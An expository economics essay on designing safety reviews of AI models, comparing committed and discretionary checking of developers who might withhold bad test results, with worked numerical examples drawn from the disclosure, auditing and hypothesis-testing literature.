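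### A test for the value of commitment

Hancart gives a more general condition, which also applies to games that are not about evidence. The value of a policy is the most the principal can get from it when the agent responds in its own interest and breaks ties in the principal's favour. If this value is continuous at the best policy, so that a tiny change in policy causes only a tiny change in value, the principal gains nothing from commitment.

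The result also assumes that the agent has a finite number of pure strategies and that any mixture of two policies is itself a possible policy. The principal's payoff must be continuous, linear in the probabilities of the agent's strategies, and concave in the principal's policy, meaning that a mixture of two policies gives the principal at least the average of their payoffs.

The proof runs as follows:

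1. Take the best binding policy. Continuity implies that for every policy close to it, the agent has a best response that would also have given the principal its highest payoff under the best policy. Call these the favourable responses.
2. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is a nearby policy and a favourable response that fit together. The response is the agent's best reply to the policy, and no other nearby policy serves the principal better against that response.
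3. This pair gives the principal at least its highest payoff, because the original policy was among the nearby ones it could have chosen. It cannot give more, since no policy can.
4. Because the payoff is concave, a policy that beats all its neighbours also beats all distant policies. The principal therefore has no wish to change its policy, and the pair is an equilibrium without commitment.

The equilibrium policy need not be the original one, but it is worth the same.

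Hancart's condition covers cases where the agent's behaviour changes abruptly, provided the change does not affect the principal's payoff at that point. In his first example, a principal invests in one of two goods, and an agent with Dye-type evidence about his own productivity can also secretly improve his skills. The agent is willing to do so if the principal invests in the good the agent prefers, but stops as soon as the principal switches to the other. At the switching point the principal invests nothing, so the agent's skills add nothing to the principal's payoff and the value stays continuous.

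### How the constructed example escapes

In the constructed example, the abrupt change matters a great deal. The committed reviewer gets 0.64 at a checking rate of 40%. Just below that rate, every developer with a bad result withholds it, and a reviewer that approves the unchecked files gets:

0.8 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) − 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 10) = −0.60

A fall from 0.64 to −0.60 is a discontinuity at the best policy, so Hancart's condition does not rule out a value of commitment.

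But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and a discontinuity alone does not prove that commitment has value. Suppose checks did not reduce the reviewer's payoff. A reviewer committed to a 40% rate would get 0.80, and its payoff would still drop sharply if it committed to a slightly lower rate. But a reviewer with discretion could check every clean file and also get 0.80, so commitment would add nothing. When each check reduces the payoff by 0.5, we know commitment has value because it does better than the only equilibrium under discretion, which is worth 0.379.

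The example differs from an evidence game in two ways. The reviewer has to pay for checks, and a developer that discloses a bad result gets r = 0.2 from a later release, which the reviewer does not control. Removing each feature in turn shows how much it contributes:

| Can the reviewer check? | Value of a later release (r) | Payoff with the best binding policy | Payoff with discretion | Value of commitment |
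|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Yes, at a cost of 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.379 | 0.22 |
| Yes, at a cost of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.379 | 0.26 |

With neither feature, the example works like Jiang's aircraft, and commitment gains the reviewer nothing. In the second row, the reviewer cannot check but gains by committing to approve exactly one clean file in five. A developer with bad results then gets 0.2 from withholding them, the same as from disclosing them, so every clean file comes from a safe model. With discretion, the reviewer approves clean files at the same rate, but some developers still withhold bad results. To get the 0.16, the reviewer has to refuse four in five clean files even though it knows the models are safe, and the developers of those models would surely object.

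### When developers want the same thing to different degrees

Hancart also gives an example in which evidence needs no checking but commitment still has value. It can be translated into a review with three possible decisions: refusal, restricted release and full release. Some developers have a good product and can submit only a clean file. The others have a bad result and can disclose it or leave it out. All developers prefer full release to restricted release, and restricted release to refusal, but restricted release is worth relatively more to those with a bad result.

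With one choice of Hancart's parameters, 40% of developers have a good product and the payoffs are:

| Decision | Developer with a good product gets | Developer with a bad result gets | Reviewer gets from a good product | Reviewer gets from a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Restricted release | 2 | 0.7 | 4 | −0.1 |
| Full release | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

A reviewer with discretion would refuse any product with a disclosed bad result, so a developer would disclose one only if a clean file also led to certain refusal. The reviewer therefore treats all developers alike, and its best option is to give them all a restricted release, for an average payoff of 1.54.

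A reviewer that can commit does better by promising a restricted release to any developer that discloses a bad result, and a lottery for clean files with a 70% chance of full release and a 30% chance of refusal. The lottery is worth 0.7 to a developer with a bad result, the same as a restricted release, so the developer discloses. The reviewer's payoff under this policy is 1.58.

To get this result, the reviewer has to keep its promise in two cases where it would rather not. Once a developer has admitted a bad result, the reviewer would rather refuse the product, and once it knows that every clean file is honest, it would rather give all those products a full release. If the reviewer made the lottery even slightly more attractive, developers with bad results would enter it, and the reviewer's payoff would drop discontinuously to about 1.40. The gain from commitment is only 0.04, and the promise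 would be hard to keep and harder to explain to a developer whose good product lost the draw.

Both kinds of developer rank the three decisions in the same order, so the theorems require more than everyone wanting approval. The example violates simple type dependence because the developers disagree about how much each step up the ranking is worth, and the lottery exploits that disagreement.

### Binding checks and informed judgement

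In all of these comparisons, the reviewer has the same information whether or not it is bound. But a reviewer with discretion may know more when it decides, because it has read the file and an experienced reader may notice something wrong.

*Audit the Auditors*, a model by Gao, Lu and Yang, weighs this advantage against the benefits of commitment. It concerns the oversight of financial auditors in the United States, who mostly reviewed one another's work until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors follow procedures and budgets set in advance. Real systems combine both approaches. The model separates them by assuming that peer reviewers have expert judgement but cannot commit, and that inspectors can commit but have no private information.

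A project is good or bad with equal probability. The auditor chooses effort β, the chance of detecting a bad project, at a cost of kβ²/2. A good project always gets a clean report, and a bad one gets a clean report with probability 1 − β. A stakeholder representing investors then verifies clean reports with intensity a, the chance of discovering the truth, at a cost of ca²/2. If verification exposes a bad project, investors save their investment I and the auditor loses L.

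Two ratios determine the result. The stakeholder's incentive to verify is i = I/c, and the auditor's incentive to work is l = L/k.

**Judgement.** The stakeholder sees a private signal s about the project and then chooses how hard to verify. The auditor's effort is already in the past, so the stakeholder considers only the chance that this particular report is wrong:

a(s) = i × Pr(bad project | clean report, s)

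The auditor suffers a penalty only when a bad project comes to light. Its effort therefore depends on ā, the average intensity of verification when the project is bad:

β = (l/2)·ā

**Commitment.** The stakeholder announces a single intensity a, and the auditor responds with β = (l/2)·a. The stakeholder takes this response into account, and its best choice solves:

3l·a² − (8 + 4il)·a + 2i(l + 2) = 0

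The equation is easier to interpret when rearranged:

(i/2)(1 − β) + (il/4)(1 − a) + (l/8)a² = (1 − β/2)·a

The right-hand side is the marginal cost of verifying more. The first term on the left is the benefit of catching more bad projects at the current level of effort. If it were the only term on the left, the equation would give the same answer as judgement with a useless signal. The second term is the benefit of the extra effort that the threat of verification induces, and the third is the saving from having fewer clean reports to verify. A stakeholder who chooses after the report arrives ignores the second and third terms.

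The model's results below assume i = l = 0.5. The loss is the average cost of undetected bad projects and verification, as a share of the investment. A signal that works 10% of the time reveals the truth in 10% of cases and nothing otherwise.

| Arrangement | Verification when the project is bad | Auditor's effort | Undetected bad projects | Stakeholder's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 0.29 | 0.073 | 32.8% | 0.410 |
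| Judgement, useless signal | 0.24 | 0.061 | 35.6% | 0.413 |
| Judgement, signal works 10% of the time | 0.27 | 0.067 | 34.2% | 0.404 |
| Judgement, perfect signal | 0.50 | 0.125 | 21.9% | 0.328 |

When the signal is useless, commitment leads to more verification and more effort than judgement does, and the stakeholder is slightly better off. A useful signal helps judgement in two ways. The stakeholder can verify where a failure is likely and skip verification elsewhere, and with a perfect signal it never verifies a good project. The auditor also works harder, because more of the verification falls on bad projects, the only ones that can get the auditor into trouble.

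*Audit the Auditors* proves that the stakeholder's payoff from judgement rises steadily as the signal improves, and that judgement beats commitment only once the signal is informative enough. In this numerical case, commitment had only a tiny advantage to begin with, and a signal that works about 3% of the time is enough for judgement to beat it.

If the aim is to minimise undetected failures, judgement is better only once the signal works about 20% of the time. When the signal works between 3% and 20% of the time, the stakeholder still prefers judgement, because the savings on verification outweigh the extra bad projects that get through. The public might choose differently if it bears harm that the stakeholder ignores.

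Higher verification costs favour commitment. A stakeholder with a perfect signal verifies a report it knows to be wrong with intensity i, which drops from 0.50 to 0.25 if the verification cost c doubles. Expert suspicion is of little use when verification is too costly, and the auditor knows this. Commitment also becomes less effective, but by a smaller amount. In the numerical case, doubling c raises how often the signal must work for the stakeholder to prefer judgement from 2.9% to 3.5% of the time. For judgement to leave fewer failures undetected, the signal must work about 22% of the time, up from 20%. These shifts are small, and the choice between commitment and judgement depends much more on how good the signal is.

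Larger penalties for the auditor also favour commitment. If the penalty l rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an uncommitted stakeholder with a useless signal relies on the auditor's greater effort and reduces verification from 0.242 to 0.236. A committed stakeholder increases verification from 0.29 to 0.33, because each unit induces more effort from the auditor. The uncommitted stakeholder's reduction resembles what happened in the constructed example when a legislature raised the penalty for concealment.

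The auditor in this model chooses how hard to work and then reports truthfully. The model therefore covers careless examination, not the hiding of bad results, and its thresholds do not apply directly to a developer that decides what to disclose. Gao and colleagues offer the model as a possible explanation for mixed findings about audit oversight. Those findings belong with the evidence from older regulators.

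### Warning signs in the constructed example

We can make the same comparison for disclosure. Suppose that some clean files look suspicious to an experienced reader, perhaps because the test dates leave an unexplained gap. This happens with 60% of the files that hide a bad result and 10% of the honest ones. The developer cannot tell whether its file will look suspicious.

A reviewer with discretion now checks only suspicious files. It needs to catch 40% of withheld results to keep developers indifferent, so it checks two-thirds of the suspicious files. As before, it is willing to check only if about one in twenty of the files it is considering hides something. Because honest developers rarely produce suspicious files, the suspicious group reaches that proportion when developers withhold 3.5% of bad results, down from 21% without the warning signs. The reviewer's payoff rises from 0.379 to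 0.730, above the 0.64 from a binding lottery that ignores the signs.

Judgement beats the lottery only if the signs are informative enough. If at least 40% of misleading files look suspicious, judgement does better when honest files look suspicious less than 38% as often as misleading ones. Here the ratio is 17%. Raising the cost of a check from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the break-even ratio from 38% to 37%, so the signs have to be slightly more informative. *Audit the Auditors* finds an effect in the same direction.

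A reviewer could in principle have both advantages by binding itself to check two-thirds of suspicious files. Every developer would disclose, and the reviewer's payoff would be 0.773. But outsiders cannot see whether a file struck the reviewer as suspicious, and a reviewer that wants to avoid a check can decide that nothing looked wrong. The reviewer would have to publish a list of warning signs to make the promise verifiable, and developers would then know what to remove.

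Economists call this a choice between commitment and flexibility. Halac and Yared (2020) study it together with costly checks in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*. In the constructed example, flexibility matters most when the signs of a misleading file change. Suppose everyone knows that developers have learned to tidy their files, so that only 30% of misleading files look suspicious instead of 60%. The table compares four arrangements before and after this change, including one in which the reviewer draws 20% of clean files by binding lottery and uses its judgement for the rest.

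| Arrangement | Payoff when 60% of misleading files look suspicious | Payoff when 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement alone | 0.730 | 0.373 |
| Binding lottery for 40% of clean files | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Binding rule to check two-thirds of suspicious files | 0.773 | −0.847 |
| Binding lottery for 20%, then judgement | 0.663 | 0.606 |

The rule based on warning signs is the best arrangement in the first column and by far the worst in the second. In the second column it catches only 20% of withheld results, so every developer with a bad result withholds it, and the rule requires the reviewer to approve most of the misleading files. A reviewer with discretion notices the change and starts to check some files that look normal. This reviewer's payoff still falls to slightly below the 0.379 it would get with no warning signs, because developers withhold 27% of their bad results when the reviewer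 so rarely checks normal-looking files.

The lottery for 40% of files is unaffected, because it never depended on the signs. A reviewer that combines a smaller lottery with judgement benefits less from good signs, because it checks fewer suspicious files when the lottery supplies some of the checks. However, it loses little when the signs deteriorate. If the signs carried no information, the small lottery would add nothing, because the reviewer would cut its other checks until developers were again indifferent, and the payoff would return to 0.379.

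## Does the prospect of scrutiny make developers test more or less?

In the constructed example, every developer tests its model, and testing doesn't lower its payoff. Suppose instead that each developer decides whether to test, and that testing lowers its payoff by k. A developer that skips the tests has no bad result to report, so it submits a clean file, and a reviewer who checks for withheld results finds none.

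Under the best binding policy so far, the reviewer checks 40% of clean files and approves every file in which it finds nothing. A developer that tests and reports honestly gets an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, minus k. A developer that doesn't test is always approved and gets 1, so it prefers not to test even if the tests are free. If every developer skips testing, the reviewer approves safe and unsafe models alike, and its average payoff falls from 0.64 to −1.4.

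### Duties to disclose

A legal duty to disclose can discourage testing in the same way. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes a paradox in which a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary and testing is free, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding the result, so the seller has to test and show what it found. If disclosure is mandatory and sellers obey, buyers infer from silence that the seller did not test, and they have no reason to think its product is worse than average.

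The effect can be shown by adding testing costs to the earlier model, in which scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. A developer's payoff is the reviewer's estimate of its score. Suppose testing costs 0.1 for three-quarters of developers and 0.3 for the rest.

If disclosure is voluntary, the reviewer again treats silence as a score of 1/3. A developer that tests and discloses only higher scores gets 0.556 on average. Testing therefore adds 0.222 to its payoff, which justifies a cost of 0.1 but not 0.3. Under a duty to disclose, a developer that tests gets its true score, which averages 0.5. A developer that doesn't test also gets 0.5, so no developer tests.

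| | Voluntary disclosure | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that test | 75% | None |
| Developers that disclose a score | 50% | None |
| Reviewer's average squared error | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| Developers' average payoff after testing costs | 0.425 | 0.500 |

The reviewer is better informed under voluntary disclosure, but the developers are worse off as a group. Each developer tests to avoid the suspicion it would face if it disclosed nothing, yet the reviewer's estimates average 0.5 whatever the developers do. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. He distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the item for sale. A safety test provides more than foreknowledge if someone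 can use the result to repair the model or keep it off the market.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) finds that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In its model, firms can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause, at a cost that differs between firms. Even when firms must disclose the results, testing has some value to them because they can adjust their prices accordingly. But testing is worth less to the firm than to society, and exactly half as much if demand is linear.

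Voluntary disclosure makes testing more valuable to a firm because the firm can keep quiet about a bad result, and because a firm that never tested suffers from consumers' suspicion. More firms therefore test, and consumers learn of more good results. But consumers also buy dangerous products whose makers stayed silent, and avoid some reasonable products whose makers never tested. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

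Their argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker in a safety review than in a consumer market. The extra tests benefit society because good results persuade more people to buy a product that is safer than they thought. A safety reviewer mainly needs the bad results, which developers still withhold.

Earlier research found that a duty to disclose leads to the ideal outcome if buyer and seller know equally little before the seller investigates, but *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that this no longer holds when the seller already knows more. An AI developer often does, since it has watched the model during training and has tested similar ones.

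Liability can make the choice of disclosure rule less important. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules are equivalent when firms must pay for any harm regardless of fault, because consumers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk. In the constructed example with k = 0.1, a developer would test and disclose without any checks if it had to pay a little over 1.3, about an eighth of the reviewer's loss of 10, whenever it released an unsafe model. If victims could trace the harm to the model only half the time, the payment would have to be twice as large.

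### Requiring the tests

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if the government could also regulate testing perfectly. Real testing rules are narrower. American bicycle makers have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke.

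A testing requirement also works only if someone can tell whether the tests took place. In the constructed example, suppose a check reveals missing tests and the reviewer treats them like a withheld result. A developer then gets an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 if it skips the tests and 0.74 if it runs them at a cost of k = 0.1. It would still test if the cost were six times as high. The reviewer's payoff returns to 0.64 at the same checking rate of 40%.

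Carpenter and Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that firms test more under approval regulation because the regulator sets a higher bar for release than the firms would set for themselves. Drug regulators can enforce a testing requirement partly because trials are hard to hide. A company needs clearance before it studies a new drug in people, and the hospitals, funders and statisticians involved all know about the trial. Carpenter and Ezell count this visibility among the conditions that make approval regulation work, and warn that frontier AI does not meet all of them.

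A reviewer may not know which tests are possible. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study an agent who can conceal some of its options from a principal, as when a firm proposes experiments to a regulator. The regulator can verify any experiment the firm reveals but cannot order one it has never heard of. To keep the agent from hiding options, the principal has to promise that revealing more will never leave the agent worse off. Under the best rule, the principal treats some ranges of agents as it would if it knew their options, and gives all the agents in other ranges the same payoff, however much they reveal. A laboratory that invents a harsher test would therefore need an assurance that revealing the test will not leave the laboratory worse off.

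### The approval standard as a screen

The discussion so far has assumed that developers are uncertain about their models before they test them. If they already have a good idea of a model's quality, the cost of a test can deter those who expect to fail. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a drug company that knows whether its drug works. A trial costs $10 million, and 80% of effective drugs pass it, compared with 5% of ineffective ones.

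If approval is worth $100 million, a company whose worthless drug has a 5% chance of approval expects to earn $5 million from a $10 million trial, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to earn $50 million, a profit of $40 million, so it does. With 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be worthless, even though the statistical test has not changed.

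To remove the profit, the regulator has to reduce the false-positive rate, the chance that a worthless drug passes, to the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, which is 1% here. A stricter standard also rejects more of the drugs that work, unless the company pays for a larger trial. The table is based on the assumptions that the trial stays the same size and that its results are normally distributed.

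| False-positive rate | Expected profit on a worthless drug if approval is worth $1 billion | Effective drugs that pass | Lowest value of approval at which an effective drug is worth testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million | 80% | $12.5 million |
| 1% | 0 | 56% | $17.7 million |
| 0.5% | −$5 million | 46% | $21.5 million |

A single standard therefore suits some markets better than others. The 5% standard encourages companies to seek approval for worthless drugs in the largest markets, while the 1% standard keeps out an effective treatment for a rare disease that would earn its maker $15 million.

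Bates and colleagues propose a licence that limits the company's profit according to the evidence. For any worthless drug, the average profit the licence allows must be no more than the cost of the trial. If the trial costs $10 million, passing the 5% test could earn a licence for up to $200 million, since 0.05 × 200 = 10. Alternatively, a licence could allow $1 billion, but only for a result that a worthless drug would produce 1% of the time. The profit allowed divided by the cost of the trial is an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug is worthless. The regulator can design these licences without knowing what share of drugs are worthless.

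The regulator has to commit to the standard for the same reason that a reviewer has to commit to its checks. When the false-positive rate is just below 1%, only companies with effective drugs apply, so the regulator would want to approve even the drugs that fail their trials.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose both whether to run a trial and how large to make it. A looser standard draws in weaker products, as before. Companies whose products are worse than existing ones run the smallest trial allowed, presumably because luck matters most in a small trial. The regulator in this model also wants to avoid losing good products, including those whose makers never apply. Hossain and colleagues report that the customary 5% standard fits the median revenues in three categories of drugs. This makes the model plausible but does not show that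 companies decide this way.

Subsidies can bring back some of the good products that a strict standard deters. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers developers that are unsure whether their products work. The regulator refunds part of the cost of the trials only if the product wins approval. In the example with the 5% standard, refunding half the cost would add $4 million to the expected payoff of a company with an effective drug, but only $0.25 million if the drug were worthless. In simulations with data on antibiotics, combining a subsidy with trials in stages increased the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard single trials.

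Raising the certification standard does not necessarily increase the total amount of testing. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) models a market in which sellers choose their own tests. In this model, a higher standard can make the market more efficient while reducing what sellers spend on tests.

A screen can also fail because of what the regulator requires. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the licence idea to AI services that a regulator can test only from outside. Suppose a service has to be at least 80% accurate for each of two groups of users. One model is 100% accurate for the first group and 70% for the second, and another has the opposite scores. Neither complies, but a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random achieves 85% for both groups. Singh and colleagues prove that a licence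 scheme can keep out every non-compliant provider and retain every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant. A checklist of separate requirements usually fails this condition, in which case the regulator has to let such mixtures in or turn away some providers that comply.

### Who decides when there is enough evidence?

Tests often take place in rounds, and the reviewer can ask for another round before it decides. If the developer pays for the tests, the reviewer has a strong incentive to ask for more. Suppose both parties in the constructed example see the result of each round. A safe model always passes, an unsafe one passes half the time, and each round costs the developer 0.2. The developer stops testing after a failure and gets 0.2 from a later release.

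| Clean rounds required | Developer's payoff | Reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 0.74 |

One clean round of testing is too few, because the reviewer would lose on average by approving the model. If the developer can credibly refuse to run more than two rounds, the reviewer approves after two. If the reviewer can commit to a standard, it requires four, the most the developer will accept.

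If neither can commit, the developer may not test at all. Once it has paid for four clean rounds, it would run a fifth to secure approval, and the reviewer would want that extra round. A developer that foresees this demand expects to lose money overall, so it never starts testing, and both parties get 0. Here the reviewer benefits from promising to stop asking for evidence, whereas in the earlier sections it benefited from promising to keep checking.

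Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani's 2019 model compares such arrangements between a regulator and a firm. Malladi (2020) notes in *Judged in Hindsight* that the two have the same information but differ in what they can commit to. If the regulator can commit, it chooses a fixed standard. Malladi also describes a 2017 model by Andrew McClellan in which the regulator lowers its standard as the trials proceed, to persuade the firm to continue.

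In Malladi's own model, the firm knows more than the regulator and can hide failed trials. The regulator commits to a rule that sets how much approval each amount of favourable evidence will earn. It cannot learn much from seeing only successful trials, but the number of successes can still be informative because they are cheaper to produce for a firm with a good product.

In the drug example, a company can secretly repeat a $10 million trial until it succeeds. An effective drug needs 1.25 attempts on average, at a cost of $12.5 million, and a worthless one needs 20, at a cost of $200 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, a regulator that requires one success will eventually approve every worthless drug. Requiring five successes would remove the profit from a worthless drug, because they would cost $1 billion on average, while a company with an effective drug would spend $62.5 million.

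Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would be cheaper. A worthless drug would then need 100 attempts on average to pass, again costing $1 billion, and an effective one would need fewer than two, costing about $18 million. Secret repetition therefore leaves the break-even rate at 1%, as long as every attempt costs the full $10 million. If a repeat cost only $1 million, as it might for an automated software test, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

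Some firms also have unusually cheap trials or good marketing, which can make a bad product look like a good one, so Malladi's regulator cannot screen out all bad products. The regulator also worries about criticism in hindsight and tries to limit its worst possible error. With no evidence and the reviewer's stakes from the constructed example, it would approve the product for one-eleventh of the market. The error would then be 0.91 whether the product was good or bad, compared with 1 for refusing a good product and 10 for fully approving a bad one.

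If critics also blame the regulator for the cost of trials, its best rule is to accept less testing than it could get. Under this rule, it gives some approval to a firm with no evidence. It may also deny full approval to a firm that could prove its product superior, because proof at that level costs too much.

### When oversight weakens initiative

According to a well-known argument, close oversight discourages effort. In a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, a superior and a subordinate can each work to find out which project is best. If the superior finds out, she chooses the project. Otherwise, she follows the subordinate's advice. The subordinate's work therefore matters only when the superior has learned nothing. If she works harder and raises her chance of finding out from 20% to 60%, the chance that his work matters falls from 80% to 40%, so he works less.

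*Audit the Auditors* reaches the opposite conclusion, since its auditor works harder when a stakeholder verifies more reports. The results differ because the auditor is penalized when verification exposes a failure it missed. A subordinate who has done too little work suffers no penalty when the superior finds the truth, because the superior's knowledge replaces his own.

More generally, a developer's incentive to test is an average of two gains, weighted by the checking rate s:

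s × (gain from testing if a check follows) + (1 − s) × (gain from testing if no check follows)

More scrutiny leads to more testing if the gain is larger when a check follows, and to less testing if it is smaller.

Both cases can arise in the constructed example. Suppose k = 0.1 and a developer loses 2 if it releases an unsafe model, which gives it some reason to test even without checks. The table shows gains before subtracting the cost of testing.

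| What the reviewer does when it finds that tests are missing | Gain from testing if checked | Gain from testing if not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the model and imposes the penalty | 1.84 | 0.24 |
| Runs the tests itself and gives the developer the results | 0 | 0.24 |

More frequent checks strengthen developers' incentive to test under the penalty, but weaken it if the reviewer supplies the missing results. Developers then stop testing once the reviewer checks more than 58% of files, so a reviewer that raised its rate from 40% to 60% to be more careful would end up doing all the testing itself.

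Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, find a similar effect among rivals. Firms sometimes test competitors' products in the hope of getting them banned. When a regulator tests too, firms do less of this testing and may make less effort to comply with the standard. In some industries, the regulator does better to test only when a competitor brings evidence of a violation.

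A reviewer can run its own tests without causing the problem in the example if waiting for them is inconvenient enough for the developer. If the delay reduced the developer's payoff by slightly more than 0.1, the developer would run its own tests no matter how often the reviewer checked.

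## Does disclosure survive when the safety case is too complex to check fully?

Most versions of the constructed example so far have assumed that a check always finds a withheld result. In a real safety case, the missing result might be one of thousands of test runs, or it might concern a danger the reviewer has never considered. Suppose a check finds a withheld result only with probability d. If the check finds nothing, the reviewer approves the model, as they would an honest developer's.

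### When a check can miss

The reviewer catches a developer that withholds a bad result only if it checks the file and the check succeeds, which happens with probability s × d. Withholding is worth the same as disclosing when:

(1 − sd) × 1 − sd × F = r

s = [(1 − r)/(1 + F)] / d = 0.4/d

With d = 0.8, the reviewer has to check half of all clean files instead of 40%.

A check also becomes less useful to the reviewer, because it still costs 0.5 but prevents the loss of 10 only with probability d. Let μ be the chance that a clean file hides a bad result. Checking and approving unchecked are worth the same to the reviewer when:

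μ = c/(dH) = 0.05/d

With d = 0.8, μ is 0.0625, compared with 0.05 when checks are perfect. The share of bad results that developers withhold follows as before:

q = [p/(1 − p)] × [μ/(1 − μ)] = 4 × 0.0625/0.9375 ≈ 0.27

The reviewer does equally well by approving every clean file unchecked, so its payoff with discretion is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.267 × 10 ≈ 0.27. If it commits to checking half of the clean files, every developer discloses, and the reviewer's payoff is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60.

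| Detection probability d | Bad results withheld, discretion | Clean files checked, discretion | Payoff, discretion | Clean files checked, commitment | Payoff, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 21% | 40% | 0.38 | 40% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 27% | 50% | 0.27 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 67% | 0.07 | 67% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 40% | None | 0 | 80% | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 40% | None | 0 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 40% | None | 0 | 50%, refusing the rest | 0.20 |

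Discretionary checking stops when d falls below 0.55. With d = 0.5, checking is better than unchecked approval only if at least 10% of clean files hide something, and better than refusal only if no more than 8.3% do, because a check misses half of the hidden results. No value of μ meets both conditions, so the reviewer never checks. The equilibrium is then the same as when the reviewer cannot check at all, with the reviewer approving one clean file in five and developers withholding 40% of their bad results.

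In this equilibrium, the reviewer approves only 16 unsafe models out of every 1,000 models submitted, compared with 25 when checks are perfect and discretionary. But it also refuses 640 of the 800 safe models, so its average payoff is 0. If it were bound to check 80% of clean files, it would approve all 800 safe models and no unsafe ones.

The value of commitment is 0.26 when checks are perfect and rises to a peak of 0.51 at d = 0.55, where discretionary checking stops. But the promise becomes harder to keep, because at d = 0.5 the reviewer has to check 640 of every 1,000 models and finds nothing in any of them. Developers also have to be at least 80% sure that the reviewer is bound by its promise, compared with 40% when checks are perfect. Otherwise, even a promise to check every clean file will not deter them.

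If d is below 0.4, checking every clean file does not deter withholding, even if everyone believes the reviewer's promise to do so. At d = 0.3, withholding is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, twice as much as disclosing. The reviewer can restore deterrence by also binding itself to refuse two in seven of the files that pass, which lowers the value of withholding to 0.2 and gives the reviewer a payoff of 0.17. It gets a slightly higher payoff, 0.20, if it checks half of the clean files, approves those that pass and refuses the other half unchecked. Under both policies, the reviewer knowingly refuses some safe models. If d is below 0.25, checks no longer help, and the reviewer does best to approve one in five clean files at random.

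A larger penalty F would help a committed reviewer, since raising F from 1 to 3 reduces the lowest workable d from 0.4 to 0.2. If the reviewer has discretion, a larger penalty does not restore checking below d = 0.55, because the reviewer does not collect it.

A committed reviewer also has to know how good its checks are, or it may set a checking rate too low to deter anyone, as with the hurried staff in the earlier example. If it believes that d is 0.8 and commits to checking half of the clean files, but d is really 0.5, it loses 0.95 on average. It can estimate d by having a second team remove known results from some practice files and count how many removals the reviewers miss.

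### The cherry-picking trap

A developer can mislead a reviewer without withholding any particular result. It usually chooses which model version to submit, which deployment to propose and which argument to make, and it may pick whatever suits it best. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study a proposer who privately sees a set of workable options and puts one forward. The responder can evaluate that option with probability λ; otherwise, she knows only that the proposer chose it.

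Their main example has eight options. Each has a value x, drawn at random from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. If the responder approves an option, the proposer gets x and the responder gets 2 − x. If she refuses, both get 0. Options with x below 2 therefore benefit both parties. A randomly chosen option has an 86% chance of doing so, and the responder would accept one unseen.

The proposer can offer the option he likes best overall, or the one he likes best among those that benefit both sides. A responder who understands the proposal accepts only the second. If a responder who cannot evaluate it always accepted, the proposer would offer his overall favourite so often that accepting would leave her worse off. If she always refused, he would have no reason to offer anything harmful, and she should accept. So she accepts some of the time, as the reviewer does in the constructed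 example.

With a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal, the proposer offers a mutually beneficial option from about 84% of the sets he might face. He offers a harmful one only if it is worth about three times as much to him. Even so, a responder who cannot evaluate the proposal accepts only 17% of the time, and the overall acceptance rate is:

0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.17 ≈ 34%

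As the number of options grows, the acceptance rate falls to 25%, even though the proposer almost always offers something mutually beneficial. Only responders who can judge the proposal for themselves accept it. The proposer's best mutually beneficial option leaves the responder with almost no gain, so a responder who can't judge the proposal refuses it if there is even a tiny chance that it is harmful.

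Up to a point, both sides gain when the responder can evaluate more proposals. If her chance of being able to evaluate a proposal rose from one in four to one in two, the proposer would make the same choices as before, but the acceptance rate and both parties' payoffs would double. Once she understands about two-thirds of proposals, she starts to accept the others without question, and further improvements in her understanding hurt the proposer. If a reviewer often refuses a developer's models out of caution, the developer therefore has a selfish reason to help the reviewer understand them.

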